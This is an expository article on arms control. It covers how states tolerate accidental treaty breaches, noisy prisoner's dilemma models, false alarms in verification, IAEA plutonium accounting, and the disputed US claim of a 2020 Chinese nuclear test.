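# Tolerance of accidental violations in arms control and international reciprocity

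## Why an accidental breach can unravel a reciprocal agreement

In arms control agreements, states agree to limit, reduce or give up certain weapons, or to refrain from certain military acts such as nuclear tests. These agreements range from treaties with hundreds of pages of rules to simple understandings between two governments. The large organisations that carry them out make mistakes. A missile crew may misunderstand an order, a test explosion may be bigger than its designers calculated, or a ministry may forget to send a notification. Each of these can be an accidental breach, meaning a violation that the government responsible did not intend. The other parties then have to decide how much to tolerate, usually without knowing for certain that the breach was a mistake.

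States must decide for themselves how to respond to a breach because nobody else will do it for them. International courts hear only the disputes that the states concerned agree to bring, and they have no police to enforce their judgments. Political scientists call this lack of a government above governments anarchy. Oye (1985) argues in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that states cannot guarantee they will keep their promises, because they cannot hand final control over their conduct to a higher authority.

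Reciprocity, or answering like with like, fills part of the gap. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of spy satellites. Two rival powers can leave each other's satellites alone because each expects to lose its own if it attacks the other's. The threat works only if both governments care enough about later years, which political scientists call a long "shadow of the future", and would detect an attack soon enough to retaliate.

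The threat of retaliation deters deliberate cheating but cannot deter accidental breaches. The other side still has some reason to retaliate after an accident, if only to keep the threat credible.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists usually study this problem with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states, A and B, have agreed to keep no more than 100 missile launchers each. Every year each government chooses, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep to the limit ("cooperate") or exceed it ("defect"). The points in the table show how much each government values each result.

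| | B keeps the limit | B exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| **A exceeds it** | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

The payoffs 3, 5, 1 and 0 are a convention, which Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) describe in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* as the most common in the literature. Their order matters. A state does best with an advantage over a rival that complies, next best when both comply, worse in an open race, and worst when it alone complies. The payoffs also make two years of mutual restraint (3 + 3) worth more than a year of advantage followed by a year of disadvantage (5 + 0).

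If the game lasts a single year, A does better by exceeding the limit whatever B does, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if B complies and 1 instead of 0 if B doesn't. The same is true for B, so both exceed the limit and get 1. Repeating the game changes A's incentives, because B can make its conduct next year depend on A's conduct this year. The best-known rule for doing this is tit-for-tat: cooperate first, then do whatever the other side was last seen to do.

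Suppose B plays tit-for-tat and A considers cheating for one year. A gains 2 points that year, since it gets 5 instead of 3. The next year B exceeds the limit in reply, and A, back in compliance, loses 3 points, since it gets 0 instead of 3. Cheating therefore benefits A only if it values next year's points at less than two thirds of this year's.

Fearon did a similar calculation for a harsher rule, the "grim trigger", under which any observed breach ends cooperation for good, and he included the time that the other side needs to detect a breach and respond. With payoffs of 3, 5 and 1, the threat would still deter a government that discounts the future at 10 percent a year even if detection and response took almost seven years. This result assumes that no mistakes occur. If they do, a single false alarm, meaning a signal of violation when there was none, ends the agreement permanently.

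Fearon objects that scholars used the prisoner's dilemma to model how states reach agreements, when it describes only the later problem of enforcing terms already settled. He adds that analysts have no reliable way to assign the payoffs in a real case. The figures below therefore illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates of the harm a broken treaty does.

### One mistake and its echo

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised, the first in 1978. Game theorists and others submitted strategies for the repeated game, 14 for the first tournament and 63 for the second. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest strategy and won both. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) point out in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* that the tournaments hid a weakness in tit-for-tat because they were free of error.

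Let both A and B play tit-for-tat, and let A exceed the limit by mistake in year 2.

| Year | A | B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keeps the limit | keeps the limit | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | exceeds it by mistake | keeps the limit | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | keeps the limit | exceeds it in reply | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | exceeds it in reply | keeps the limit | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | keeps the limit | exceeds it in reply | 0 | 5 |

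In year 3, A returns to compliance because it copies B's compliance in year 2, while B retaliates because it copies A's mistake. In year 4, A copies that retaliation, while B copies A's return to the limit. This alternating retaliation after a single error is called an echo, and nothing in the rule can end it. Each government now gets 5 and 0 in alternate years, an average of 2.5 instead of the 3 it got before. Both are a sixth worse off, although the policy they follow sounds fair and moderate.

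Only another error changes the echo, and it may either restore the agreement or make things worse. In every year of the echo, one state is due to comply and the other is due to retaliate. If the second state fails to retaliate, say because an official delays the order, both comply that year, each copies the other's compliance, and the agreement recovers. If instead the first state fails to comply, both exceed the limit that year. Each then copies the other's excess, and they stay in mutual defection, worth 1 a year to each. A further error would only restart the echo.

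When the two states are equally prone to error, the chances of moving between these conditions imply that, in the long run, the pair spends a quarter of its time in full compliance, half in the echo and a quarter in mutual defection. The average payoff is then 3 × ¼ + 2.5 × ½ + 1 × ¼ = 2.25. The formula of Imhof and colleagues, the plain average of the four payoffs, gives the same figure. Two governments would also average 2.25 if each tossed a coin every year to decide whether to honour the agreement.

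The payoff of 2.25 does not depend on how often errors occur. Rarer errors start fewer echoes of retaliation, but each echo lasts longer because it takes another error to end it. Molander (1985) likewise found, in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise, meaning errors that make what one side observes differ from what the other side intended.

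This is probably too gloomy for actual agreements, since the result concerns a game that never ends. If each state errs in one year out of a hundred, the first slip comes after about fifty years on average, and the chance of at least one slip within thirty years is about 45 percent. A treaty could well expire before a mistake sets off any retaliation. Governments can also talk to each other, which the players in this game cannot do. But real retaliation is harder to reverse than a move in a game. A state that has built twenty extra launchers in reply to a mistake has committed factories, crews and budgets to them, and may not go back to 100 the next year as the rule requires.

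### Errors of execution and errors of observation

Noise can come from errors of execution or errors of observation. In an error of execution, a government chooses one thing and its own organisation does another, as when a test exceeds its planned size or a commander disobeys an order. In an error of observation, the government does what it chose to do but the other side misjudges its conduct, as when a seismic station registers an earthquake that looks like an explosion or an analyst counts fuel trucks as launchers. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) includes both among the sources of uncertainty in historical arms races, listing "problems of control" alongside imperfect intelligence and problems of interpretation.

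Under tit-for-tat, if B misreads A's compliance as a breach, B exceeds the limit the next year, which has the same effect as an accidental breach by B. The echo begins, and the long-run average is again 2.25.

The two kinds of error have very different political effects because they leave different records. After an error of execution, both governments' records show that A exceeded the limit in year 2, so they can dispute only whether A meant to. After an error of observation, they disagree about the events themselves. B's records show that A broke the agreement in year 2 and that B responded in year 3. A's records show no breach in year 2, so A sees B's action in year 3 as an unprovoked first breach. When A retaliates in year 4, both governments consider themselves the injured party, and each can honestly tell its parliament that the other started it.

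This difference determines which remedies can work. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) defines noise as random errors in implementing a choice and compares several repairs to tit-for-tat, including contrition. A contrite state that has exceeded the limit by mistake accepts the retaliation and does not answer it. In the table above, A would take its 0 in year 3 and keep to the limit in year 4, when B would do the same, ending the quarrel after one exchange. But A can be contrite only about a breach it knows of. If B's analysts miscounted, A has nothing to regret, and B believes its retaliation was justified.

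Timing adds to the confusion because governments build, test, detect and respond on different schedules, while the standard game has both players move at once. In *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, Park et al. (2022) studied players who take turns and observed that they base their decisions on different histories, since the latest events one player remembers are not the latest the other considers. This makes cooperation harder to coordinate even when nobody has misread anything.

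### Four kinds of breach

The game has only one kind of breach, but diplomats and lawyers need to distinguish more. Four kinds are enough for most purposes, and the launcher agreement between A and B can illustrate them with a few added rules.

An accidental breach is one that the responsible government did not intend. Suppose A's navy takes four launchers out of storage for an exercise because a clerk had recorded them as scrap, and for a month A has 104 launchers.

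A technical breach violates a detailed rule without harming the agreement's purpose. For example, the agreement requires thirty days' notice before either state moves a launcher between bases, and state A gives only twenty-eight. The number of launchers stays at 100, and state B knows where they are.

In an ambiguous breach, the facts or the legal meaning of the conduct are in doubt, so the parties may honestly disagree about whether it is a breach. For example, if A builds ten vehicles that can carry either a missile or a small rocket for weather research, B may count 110 launchers while A counts 100. Negotiators cannot foresee every machine that engineers will invent, and Fearon notes that unforeseen contingencies cause trouble because they leave it unclear what would count as reneging.

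A deliberate breach needs little explanation. A hides twelve launchers in a railway tunnel and reports 100.

These kinds of breach overlap because they are defined by different criteria. Whether a breach is accidental or deliberate depends on what the government intended, whether it is technical depends on the harm it does, and whether it is ambiguous depends on what the parties know and how they read the text. A technical breach can be deliberate, as when a government sends its notices late to learn how closely the other side is watching. The state with launchers in the tunnel will blame a clerical error in its storage records if caught. B often has the same photograph whether the breach was accidental or deliberate. *Accident or Intention*, by the computer scientists Au and Nau, treats this as the central difficulty of the noisy game and proposes a method for judging whether an anomaly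 in a player's behaviour is deliberate. Their player can compare a long series of moves, while a foreign ministry may have only one incident to judge.

### What tolerance costs

If B cannot tell whether a breach was accidental or deliberate, the obvious way to stop the echo of retaliation is to let some breaches pass. Suppose that whenever one state sees the other exceed the limit, it has a one-in-three chance of overlooking the breach and otherwise retaliates. An accidental breach then sets off only two retaliations on average before one state lets the matter drop. Molander recommends a measure of this unconditional generosity and finds that a state can adopt it without opening itself to exploitation.

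B can't forgive too often, though. A single year of cheating still brings A 2 extra points. If B retaliates only two times in three, A's expected loss the next year falls from 3 points to 2, and A breaks even. If B forgives more than one time in three, A gains from occasional cheating, even if A values next year as highly as this one. If A values next year less, B has to forgive even less often to deter cheating.

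Other rules that recover from errors face the same trade-off. Under win-stay, lose-shift, the alternative that Imhof and colleagues examine, a player repeats its last move after scoring 5 or 3 and changes it after scoring 1 or 0. Two such players recover from a mistake after one round of mutual punishment, much faster than the forgiving pair above. But a rival that cheats every year finds such a player complying every second year, so it scores 5 and 1 in turn and averages 3, the same as an honest partner. Against tit-for-tat, the same rival would score 1 every year after the first.

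Large computer tournaments weakly support a middle course. Glynatsi and colleagues ran 195 strategies against one another in thousands of tournaments, some with random errors. In those with errors, the winners tended to cooperate about half the time after the other player had taken advantage of them, and the researchers advise being more generous when errors occur. Across all the strategies, however, the more forgiving ones ranked lower, with or without errors. Many of the strategies were built to exploit weak opponents, so patience may work better between two states that both want their treaty to last than it did in these tournaments.

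A margin is a more natural form of tolerance than random forgiveness, which states do not practice. Suppose B decides to ignore any count up to 105 launchers. A can then exceed the limit by four launchers through clerical error without starting an arms race. But A's generals will notice sooner or later that B does not respond to 103 launchers, or to 105, and may come to treat 105 as the number they are allowed. B then loses both five launchers' worth of advantage and the margin's protection against accidents, because another error of four would take A to 109. B must again choose between a retaliation that may start an echo and a wider margin.

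## Telling a real violation from a false alarm

B's margin of five launchers also has to cover B's own counting errors. B's satellites photograph some of A's bases on some days, clouds hide others, and analysts turn the pictures into an estimate that may be several launchers too high or too low. Before B decides how to respond to a count of 104 or 112, it needs to know how often it would get such a count if A had kept to the limit.

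### The alarm line

Monitoring of this kind is a statistical test. Suppose B's estimates scatter around the true number in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, so that about two thirds of them land within five launchers of the truth. B chooses a number above the limit, the alarm line, and treats any estimate above it as a sign of violation. The false-alarm probability, α, is the chance that an estimate crosses the line although A is complying. The detection probability, β, is the chance that it crosses the line when A really is in violation. (Many statistics textbooks use β for the chance of missing a violation, which here is 1 − β.)

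The table shows both for an A that holds exactly 100 launchers when honest and 110 when cheating.

| Alarm line | α (honest A sets off the alarm) | β (cheating A sets off the alarm) |
|---|---|---|
| 103 | 27% | 92% |
| 105 | 16% | 84% |
| 108 | 5% | 66% |
| 110 | 2% | 50% |
| 115 | 0.1% | 16% |

With the line at 105, B suspects an honest A in about one check out of six and misses a cheating A just as often. Moving the line to 110 removes most of the false alarms, but B then misses half the violations. Moving the line reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, while better measurement can reduce both. If B halves its measurement error to 2.5 launchers, a line at 105 gives an α of 2 percent and a β of 98 percent. A can also cut its risk of a false alarm at the 105 line from 16 percent to 2 percent by keeping 95 launchers instead of 100.

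A figure for β means little without the size of the violation. With the line at 110, B catches A half the time if A has 110 launchers and 98 percent of the time if A has 120.

### How much an alarm proves

Even with an α of 5 percent, a false alarm becomes likely when verification involves many checks. If B makes 20 independent checks a year on a fully compliant A, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A government that retaliates after every alarm would probably start a quarrel with an honest partner within the first year.

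B could demand stronger evidence at each check. To bring the yearly risk of a false alarm down to 5 percent, it would need an α of about 0.26 percent per check, which puts the line at 114 launchers. A single check would then catch an A with 110 launchers only 21 percent of the time. That matters less if A keeps the extra launchers all year, because 20 independent checks would have a 99 percent chance of catching it at least once. A violation that lasts a week would not be checked that many times. Both yearly figures also assume that errors are independent from one check to the next, and often they aren't. Analysts who mistake a row of fuel trucks for launchers in January will probably do so again in June.

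Even a single alarm is weaker evidence of cheating than its α suggests, because the chance that it is real also depends on how common cheating is. Suppose that 5 percent of the parties to a treaty cheat, and that the alarm goes off for 90 percent of cheats (β) and 5 percent of honest parties (α). Among 2,000 parties, an unrealistic number chosen to avoid fractions, 100 cheat and 90 of them set off the alarm. Of the 1,900 honest parties, 95 also set it off. So 90 of the 185 alarms, or about 49 percent, come from cheats. If only 1 percent of the parties cheat, the share falls to 15 percent.

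The better a treaty deters cheating, the larger the share of its alarms that are false, and the more reason governments have to doubt any particular one. In the first example, a second alarm raises the probability of cheating from 49 to about 94 percent, provided the two checks err independently. A different kind of sensor is therefore more useful than another look with the same one, which may repeat its error.

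### Plutonium that measurement cannot find

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) must tell real violations from false alarms when it checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which one cannot rule out making a nuclear explosive, which is 8 kg for plutonium. One goal of inspecting a plant is to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity over an accounting period.

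Inspectors can count sealed fuel rods but not the plutonium in a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel in acid and separates the plutonium as liquids and powders. Instead, the operator adds what came in to the opening stock, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with the plutonium it can measure in the plant. The difference is called "material unaccounted for", or MUF. Plants that divert no plutonium also report a MUF, because every measurement has an error and some plutonium sticks to pipes and tanks.

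Suppose a plant reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year containing 1 percent plutonium, and the error in its yearly balance has a standard deviation of 1 percent of the plutonium handled. These are round numbers for illustration, though industrial plants of this size exist. The plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a standard deviation of 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity of 8 kg. With α at 5 percent, a MUF above about 132 kg triggers an alarm. If the state diverts 8 kg, the chance of an alarm rises from 5 percent to 6 percent. The chance reaches 95 percent only if the state diverts about 263 kg, enough for some thirty weapons by the IAEA's measure. To detect an 8 kg diversion that reliably, the operator would have to cut the standard deviation to about 2.4 kg, or 0.03 percent of the plutonium handled.

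Balancing a plant's accounts more often would make a sudden theft easier to detect and reveal it sooner. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn pure plutonium compounds into metal weapon components in one to three weeks, so a yearly balance might come far too late. With monthly balances and the same 1 percent error, the standard deviation falls to about 6.7 kg, and the chance of detecting a sudden theft of 8 kg rises to about 33 percent. But twelve tests a year at an α of 5 percent give a plant with no theft a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm. If a state instead took two thirds of a kilogram each month, the chance of at least one alarm during the year would be 53 percent, only slightly higher than with no theft.

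The IAEA's glossary calls theft in small instalments "protracted diversion" and hiding theft inside the measurement error "diversion into MUF". It also lists other measures inspectors use, including seals, surveillance systems and environmental samples. A broken seal is no harder to notice at a large plant than at a small one. Inspectors at a large plant have to rely mostly on these measures, since a MUF of 100 kg there would neither prove diversion nor rule it out.

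### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

In February 2026 the United States made a public accusation based on evidence close to the limit of what sensors can resolve. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, including China and the United States, have not done so. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, still runs a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors.

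On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test with an explosive yield on 22 June 2020. According to the conference's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), he also said that China was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had used "decoupling" to hide its activities. Decoupling means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which weakens the shock that reaches the surrounding rock.

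The same day, Robert Floyd, executive secretary of the CTBTO (2026), said that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the signal's time as 9:18 GMT and its magnitude as about 2.75. Arise News reported that he considered it inconsistent with mining or an earthquake and believed it came from "a singular explosion". Floyd then issued a second statement for the CTBTO (2026), which said that the network had recorded two very small seismic events at 9:18, 12 seconds apart. They were far below the level of about 500 tonnes of TNT at which the network can identify a nuclear explosion, and nobody could determine their cause with confidence from these data alone.

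The two CTBTO statements are compatible because the 500-tonne figure refers to identifying the source of a tremor, and a station can register tremors too weak to identify. The absence of an alarm is strong evidence against a test of several thousand tonnes. But β is low for explosions well below 500 tonnes, so the absence of an alarm is almost no evidence against a test whose tremor looked like that of a ten-tonne explosion. The CTBTO's published coordinates put the two events roughly 60 km apart, which fits poorly with a single explosion, although estimated positions of such faint events may be far off.

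*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) summarises a separate analysis by NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation. NORSAR found a small signal from the region of Lop Nur, China's former test site, with strong compressional waves relative to shear waves. Explosions can produce that pattern, but so can earthquakes, particularly when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the U.S. allegation of a nuclear test.

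Decoupling could account for the weakness of the signal. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, in which the greatest recorded reduction in signal was a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and the expected reduction in rock such as that at Lop Nur was a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton test there would then look like one of 8 to 15 tons. According to the same report, a state planning to cheat would find it hard to predict how much decoupling it would get, so it too would be unsure of β. But decoupling fits a faint signal equally well whether the test was large or small, so it does little to show that there was a test at all.

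With evidence this weak, people's conclusions depend mostly on what they believed before. If, for illustration, an explosion were twice as likely as an earthquake to produce such a signal, an analyst who began with a 10 percent suspicion would move to 18 percent, and one who began at 60 percent would move to 75. One reason to start high was that China might have wanted more data, since it had conducted only 45 tests before the moratorium, as OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) points out. The State Department had also written in 2019 of probable weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018. But there were reasons for doubt as well. TWZ, a defence news site, noted that the department's April 2025 compliance report did not mention such Chinese testing. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an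 equal basis" with others, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the accusation groundless and a pretext for doing so.

DiNanno's claims about Chinese intentions cannot have come from seismometers, so Washington presumably has other intelligence. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2026) thinks the US assessments were probably made with high confidence, because members of Congress with access to them have not objected. That is weak evidence, however, and PISM itself thinks the dispute is hard to settle objectively because years have passed and there has been no on-site inspection. The treaty allows such inspections only once it is in force.

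In the autumn it was still unresolved whether China had conducted nuclear tests. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report of quiet talks between the American and Chinese governments. Kommersant's *WSJ* (2026), a Russian summary of the same report, adds that American officials had proposed radiation and seismic sensors as new means of monitoring, that China categorically denied testing, and that the next round of talks would take place in October. The United States has meanwhile tried to improve its own measurements. It set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn what a decoupled nuclear test looks like from outside, as Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) reported on 1 October.

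### Inspections that reveal too much

The parties could get better information by letting each other inspect more closely. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why they often refuse. In its model, one state may secretly arm while another watches. In each period, the watching state has some probability of detecting an attempt to arm, and the first state can raise that probability by allowing inspections.

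A deal holds only if cheating does not pay. Leaving out the discounting of later periods, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within the period, G is what the state gains if it does, k is the cost of trying, and τ is the probability of detection, the model's counterpart of β. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race, and the watching state can offer all of it as a reward for compliance. A state that cheats loses this reward if it is caught, and also if it succeeds, because its new weapons then become known.

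If G = 100, S = 20 and k = 1, the temptation on the right is 9 for a state with a 10 percent chance of success per period, and detection must be at least 39 percent likely to outweigh it. If the state can arm twice as fast, with a 20 percent chance, the temptation is 19 and the necessary detection probability rises to 94 percent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum probability the transparency requirement. This is why they expect agreements with technically advanced states, or about weapons that resemble civilian goods, to need closer monitoring.

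There is also a limit to how much openness a state will accept. Inspectors who search a base for forbidden missiles also learn where its guards stand and how well its aircraft work. If openness gives the inspecting state too great a military advantage, that state will prefer to attack or build up its own arms, and the inspected state, foreseeing this, will refuse inspections. If the limit is a detection probability of 60 percent, a deal is possible with the slower state above but not with the faster one.

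Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because, they argue, it feared that the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein. American analysts had little direct evidence of continuing programmes and took the lack of it as a sign of skilled concealment. An innocent state therefore had a reason to behave like a guilty one, which raised α for every signal based on obstruction. Their other cases are less stark but also support the argument. Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships, which they could count by espionage, but failed to limit armies and air forces. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

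In their model, the watching state may miss a violation but never raises a false alarm. If an honest state instead loses its reward 5 percent of the time, cheating is deterred only by the difference between the cheat's risk of losing the reward and the honest state's. The slower state in the example now needs a detection probability of 44 percent, and the faster one needs 100. If anything, both figures are too low, because wrongful punishment also reduces the value of the deal. False alarms therefore leave less room for agreement by raising the minimum level of monitoring needed, while the fear of espionage limits how much monitoring states will accept.

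### When better detection weakens deterrence

In all these cases everyone knows whom to suspect, but sometimes a state knows only that somebody has attacked it. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) study this problem in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, mainly with cyberattacks in mind. In their model, several potential attackers face one defender, who sees a noisy signal of whether an attack occurred and who did it, and who wants to retaliate only against the guilty party. Besides false alarms and missed attacks, the defender can misidentify the attacker. This happened in 1998, when intruders broke into American military computers by way of Abu Dhabi as the United States prepared for possible military action over Iraq. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

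When a defender suspects one potential attacker more, it suspects the others less. If two states are equally likely to attack and the evidence does not distinguish between them, each has a 50 percent chance of being responsible for an attack. If one starts to attack three times as often as the other, the other's chance falls to 25 percent. Retaliation against that state becomes less likely, so it too has more reason to attack. A defender who always blames the usual suspects gives other attackers cover, and some hackers exploit this. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics.

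Some improvements in attribution always help in this model, such as fewer false alarms or more detections that leave the attacker as identifiable as before, but others can backfire. Suppose a particular alarm means that state X is guilty 70 percent of the time, and the defender retaliates whenever she is at least 60 percent sure. Every attack by X that sets off the alarm then brings retaliation. Suppose a new forensic method sorts these alarms into two groups. In 40 percent of them X is certainly guilty, and in the other 60 percent X is 50 percent likely to be guilty. The defender has strictly better information, but she no longer retaliates in the doubtful group, so X gets away with 43 percent of the attacks that used to bring punishment. X will therefore attack more often, which makes the defender more suspicious of it and restores some of the lost deterrence.

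Detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute can do similar harm, because the new cases mix with the old ones and make the defender hesitate to retaliate in all of them. Baliga and colleagues point out that more information can also hurt an inspector who watches a single party, so the result also applies to ordinary arms control, where the doubt is about whether a breach occurred, not who committed it. The result depends on the defender deciding case by case. If she can commit in advance to a retaliation rule, deterrence improves, although the best rule may be milder than the response she would be inclined to choose when the evidence is especially ambiguous.

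## Strict and tolerant retaliation in arms-race models

A government that commits to a retaliation rule has to decide both when to respond to a breach and how much to build in response. The prisoner's dilemma omits the second decision because a state either keeps the limit or exceeds it, so one extra launcher counts the same as fifty. Arms-race models let states choose quantities, so they can show how a small error grows or fades as two rivals respond to each other.

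### Choosing how much to build

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist, developed the first well-known arms-race model around the end of the First World War. In his equations, a state arms faster the more weapons its rival has, and more slowly the heavier its own military burden. A simplified version shows the effect of stronger retaliation. Suppose that each year a state holds extra weapons equal to a fixed share of its rival's extra weapons from the year before, plus one more out of general distrust. If the share is one half, both states settle at two extra weapons. If each state matches the other in full, both add a weapon every year indefinitely.

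Richardson's states react automatically, but later models let governments choose. In their 1987 article *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, George Downs and David Rocke simulated two states that choose each turn how far to raise or lower their arms. The cost of an increase rises with the square of its size, because factories and parliaments have trouble with sudden expansion. Each state's most profitable increase is the same whatever the other does.

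A simpler formula has the same two features. Let a state that adds x weapons in a year, while its rival adds y, get a net benefit of

6x − x² − 6y

The best choice of x is 3 for any y. If both states add 3, each ends up with −9, while both would get 0 if neither added any. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, but with intermediate choices. A state that cuts its yearly increase from 3 to 2 loses only 1 point, while one that stops building loses 9. It gains 6 points for each weapon its rival forgoes in return.

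### Restraint as an offer

States that cut their arms in the hope that a rival will reciprocate are bargaining tacitly: they try to change the other side's policy through their own conduct instead of through diplomats. In a 1985 article, Downs and colleagues compared this strategy with unilateral action and formal negotiation, using arms races of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries that did not end in war. Because it leaves out races that did, the article is useful for studying how governments misread each other, but not for estimating how often misreading leads to war.

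Downs and Rocke quote the physicist Richard Garwin, who proposed a large offer in 1985. The United States would temporarily cut its nuclear forces by half, sending half its submarines to cruise in the Antarctic, piling 20 metres of earth over half its Minuteman missile silos and putting half its strategic bombers into storage. If the Soviet Union followed suit within six weeks, the cut would become permanent.

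Whether an offer of restraint benefits the state making it depends on its rival's preferences. Some rivals may prefer an open race to mutual limits, which game theorists call Deadlock. A state with Deadlock preferences will keep building arms even when its rival shows restraint. Majeski points out in *Asymmetric Power Among Agents and the Generation and Maintenance of Cooperation* that Axelrod and the political scientist Robert Keohane thought Deadlock and two other games, Stag and Chicken, were more common between states than the prisoner's dilemma.

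In the formula above, a state that cuts its increase by G weapons for one year loses G² points, and it gains 6G the next year if the rival matches the cut. Ignoring discounting, the cut is worthwhile if the chance of a match exceeds G/6. That threshold is 17 percent for a cut of one weapon and 50 percent for a complete halt. A government that doubts its rival will reciprocate should therefore start with a small cut.

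Downs and Rocke simulated this problem with three kinds of opponent. A reciprocal opponent copies its rival's last increase or decrease, and a Deadlock opponent continues its previous build-up whatever its rival does. A cautious reciprocator chooses an increase midway between its rival's last move and its own. If a state cuts its yearly increase from 3 to 1 and holds it there, a cautious reciprocator cuts its own from 3 to 2, then to 1.5 and 1.25. Downs and Rocke tested seven strategies against all three opponents and worked out which did best for every combination of beliefs about which opponent the state faced.

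Noise makes small offers hard to see. Suppose B estimates A's yearly increase in weapons with an error whose standard deviation is 2. If A cuts its increase from 3 to 2, B will see an increase of 3 or more about 31 percent of the time and conclude that A has offered nothing. If A stops building altogether, this happens only 7 percent of the time.

Governments also misread each other in a consistent direction, seeing more hostility than there is. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) recall the account of Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary in 1914, that each power saw the others' arms purchases as hostile and bought more in response. Downs and Rocke included a perceptual bias in their simulation and found the outcome very sensitive to it. A larger bias than the one they chose made tacit bargaining almost impossible, and they thought a smaller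 one would be "historically naive".

Both simulated states begin in a full-speed race, so mistakes cannot make matters much worse. When a treaty is in force, however, both sides are already restrained and have a lot to lose. *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (Downs and Rocke, 1990) extended the idea to this situation, and its publisher describes tacit bargaining as especially relevant to maintaining treaties. Once an agreement exists, each party's reaction to an apparent breach is part of the bargaining.

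### Errors that make a rival look worse or better

In 1979 the political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematicians Morton Davis and Philip Straffin modelled the superpower arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side detects the other's choice with some probability and answers in kind. Cooperation can then be rational if detection is reliable enough. The payoffs 3, 5, 1 and 0 allow a rough calculation of how reliable. Suppose that B exceeds the limit whenever it believes that A did so the year before. If A always complies, it gets 3 except after a false alarm, an average of 3(1 − α). If A always cheats, it gets 5 when B misses the breach and 1 when B detects it, an average of 5 − 4β. Compliance pays better if

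β > 0.5 + 0.75α

With B's alarm line at 105 launchers, the false-alarm rate α is 16 percent and the detection rate β is 84 percent. Compliance is then clearly better for A, because β needs to be only 62 percent. With the line at 110, β is 50 percent but needs to be about 52, so A does slightly better by cheating. Since false alarms make compliance less attractive and detections make it more attractive, an honest A has reason to want B's satellites to be accurate. But the calculation assumes that A accepts mistaken retaliation without replying. If A also plays tit-for-tat, the two states keep retaliating against each other, and the average payoff for both falls to 2.25.

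The figure of 2.25 depends on errors being equally likely in both directions. Signorino (1996), in *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty*, separated negative noise, which makes conduct look worse than it is, from positive noise, which makes it look better. In a treaty, these correspond to false alarms and missed violations.

When two tit-for-tat players face each other, the long-run outcome depends on which kind of error occurs. If only false alarms occur, one error eventually starts an echo of alternating retaliation, and another turns it into mutual defection. The players cannot return to cooperation, because neither ever mistakes a breach for compliance, and their long-run average payoff falls to 1. If only missed violations occur, overlooked breaches eventually end any quarrel and no new one begins, so the average rises to 3. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and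 no missed violations, a pair that starts in full compliance reaches permanent mutual defection after about thirty years on average.

Signorino's simulations covered many more strategies and showed the same contrast. Negative noise pushed easily provoked strategies into alternating retaliation or permanent defection, though generosity and contrition reduced the effect. Positive noise helped forgiving strategies escape these patterns but also exposed them to exploitation. Contrite tit-for-tat, in which a state accepts punishment for its own mistake, was generally among the best performers, but it corrects only errors of execution.

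*When in Doubt* (Bendor, Kramer and Stout, 1991) reports an earlier tournament of 13 strategies in a noisy game. Tit-for-tat did rather poorly, unlike in Axelrod's tournaments. The effective strategies were generous, meaning that they cooperated more than their partners did. The later tournaments of Glynatsi and colleagues, which included many exploitative strategies, suggest the opposite.

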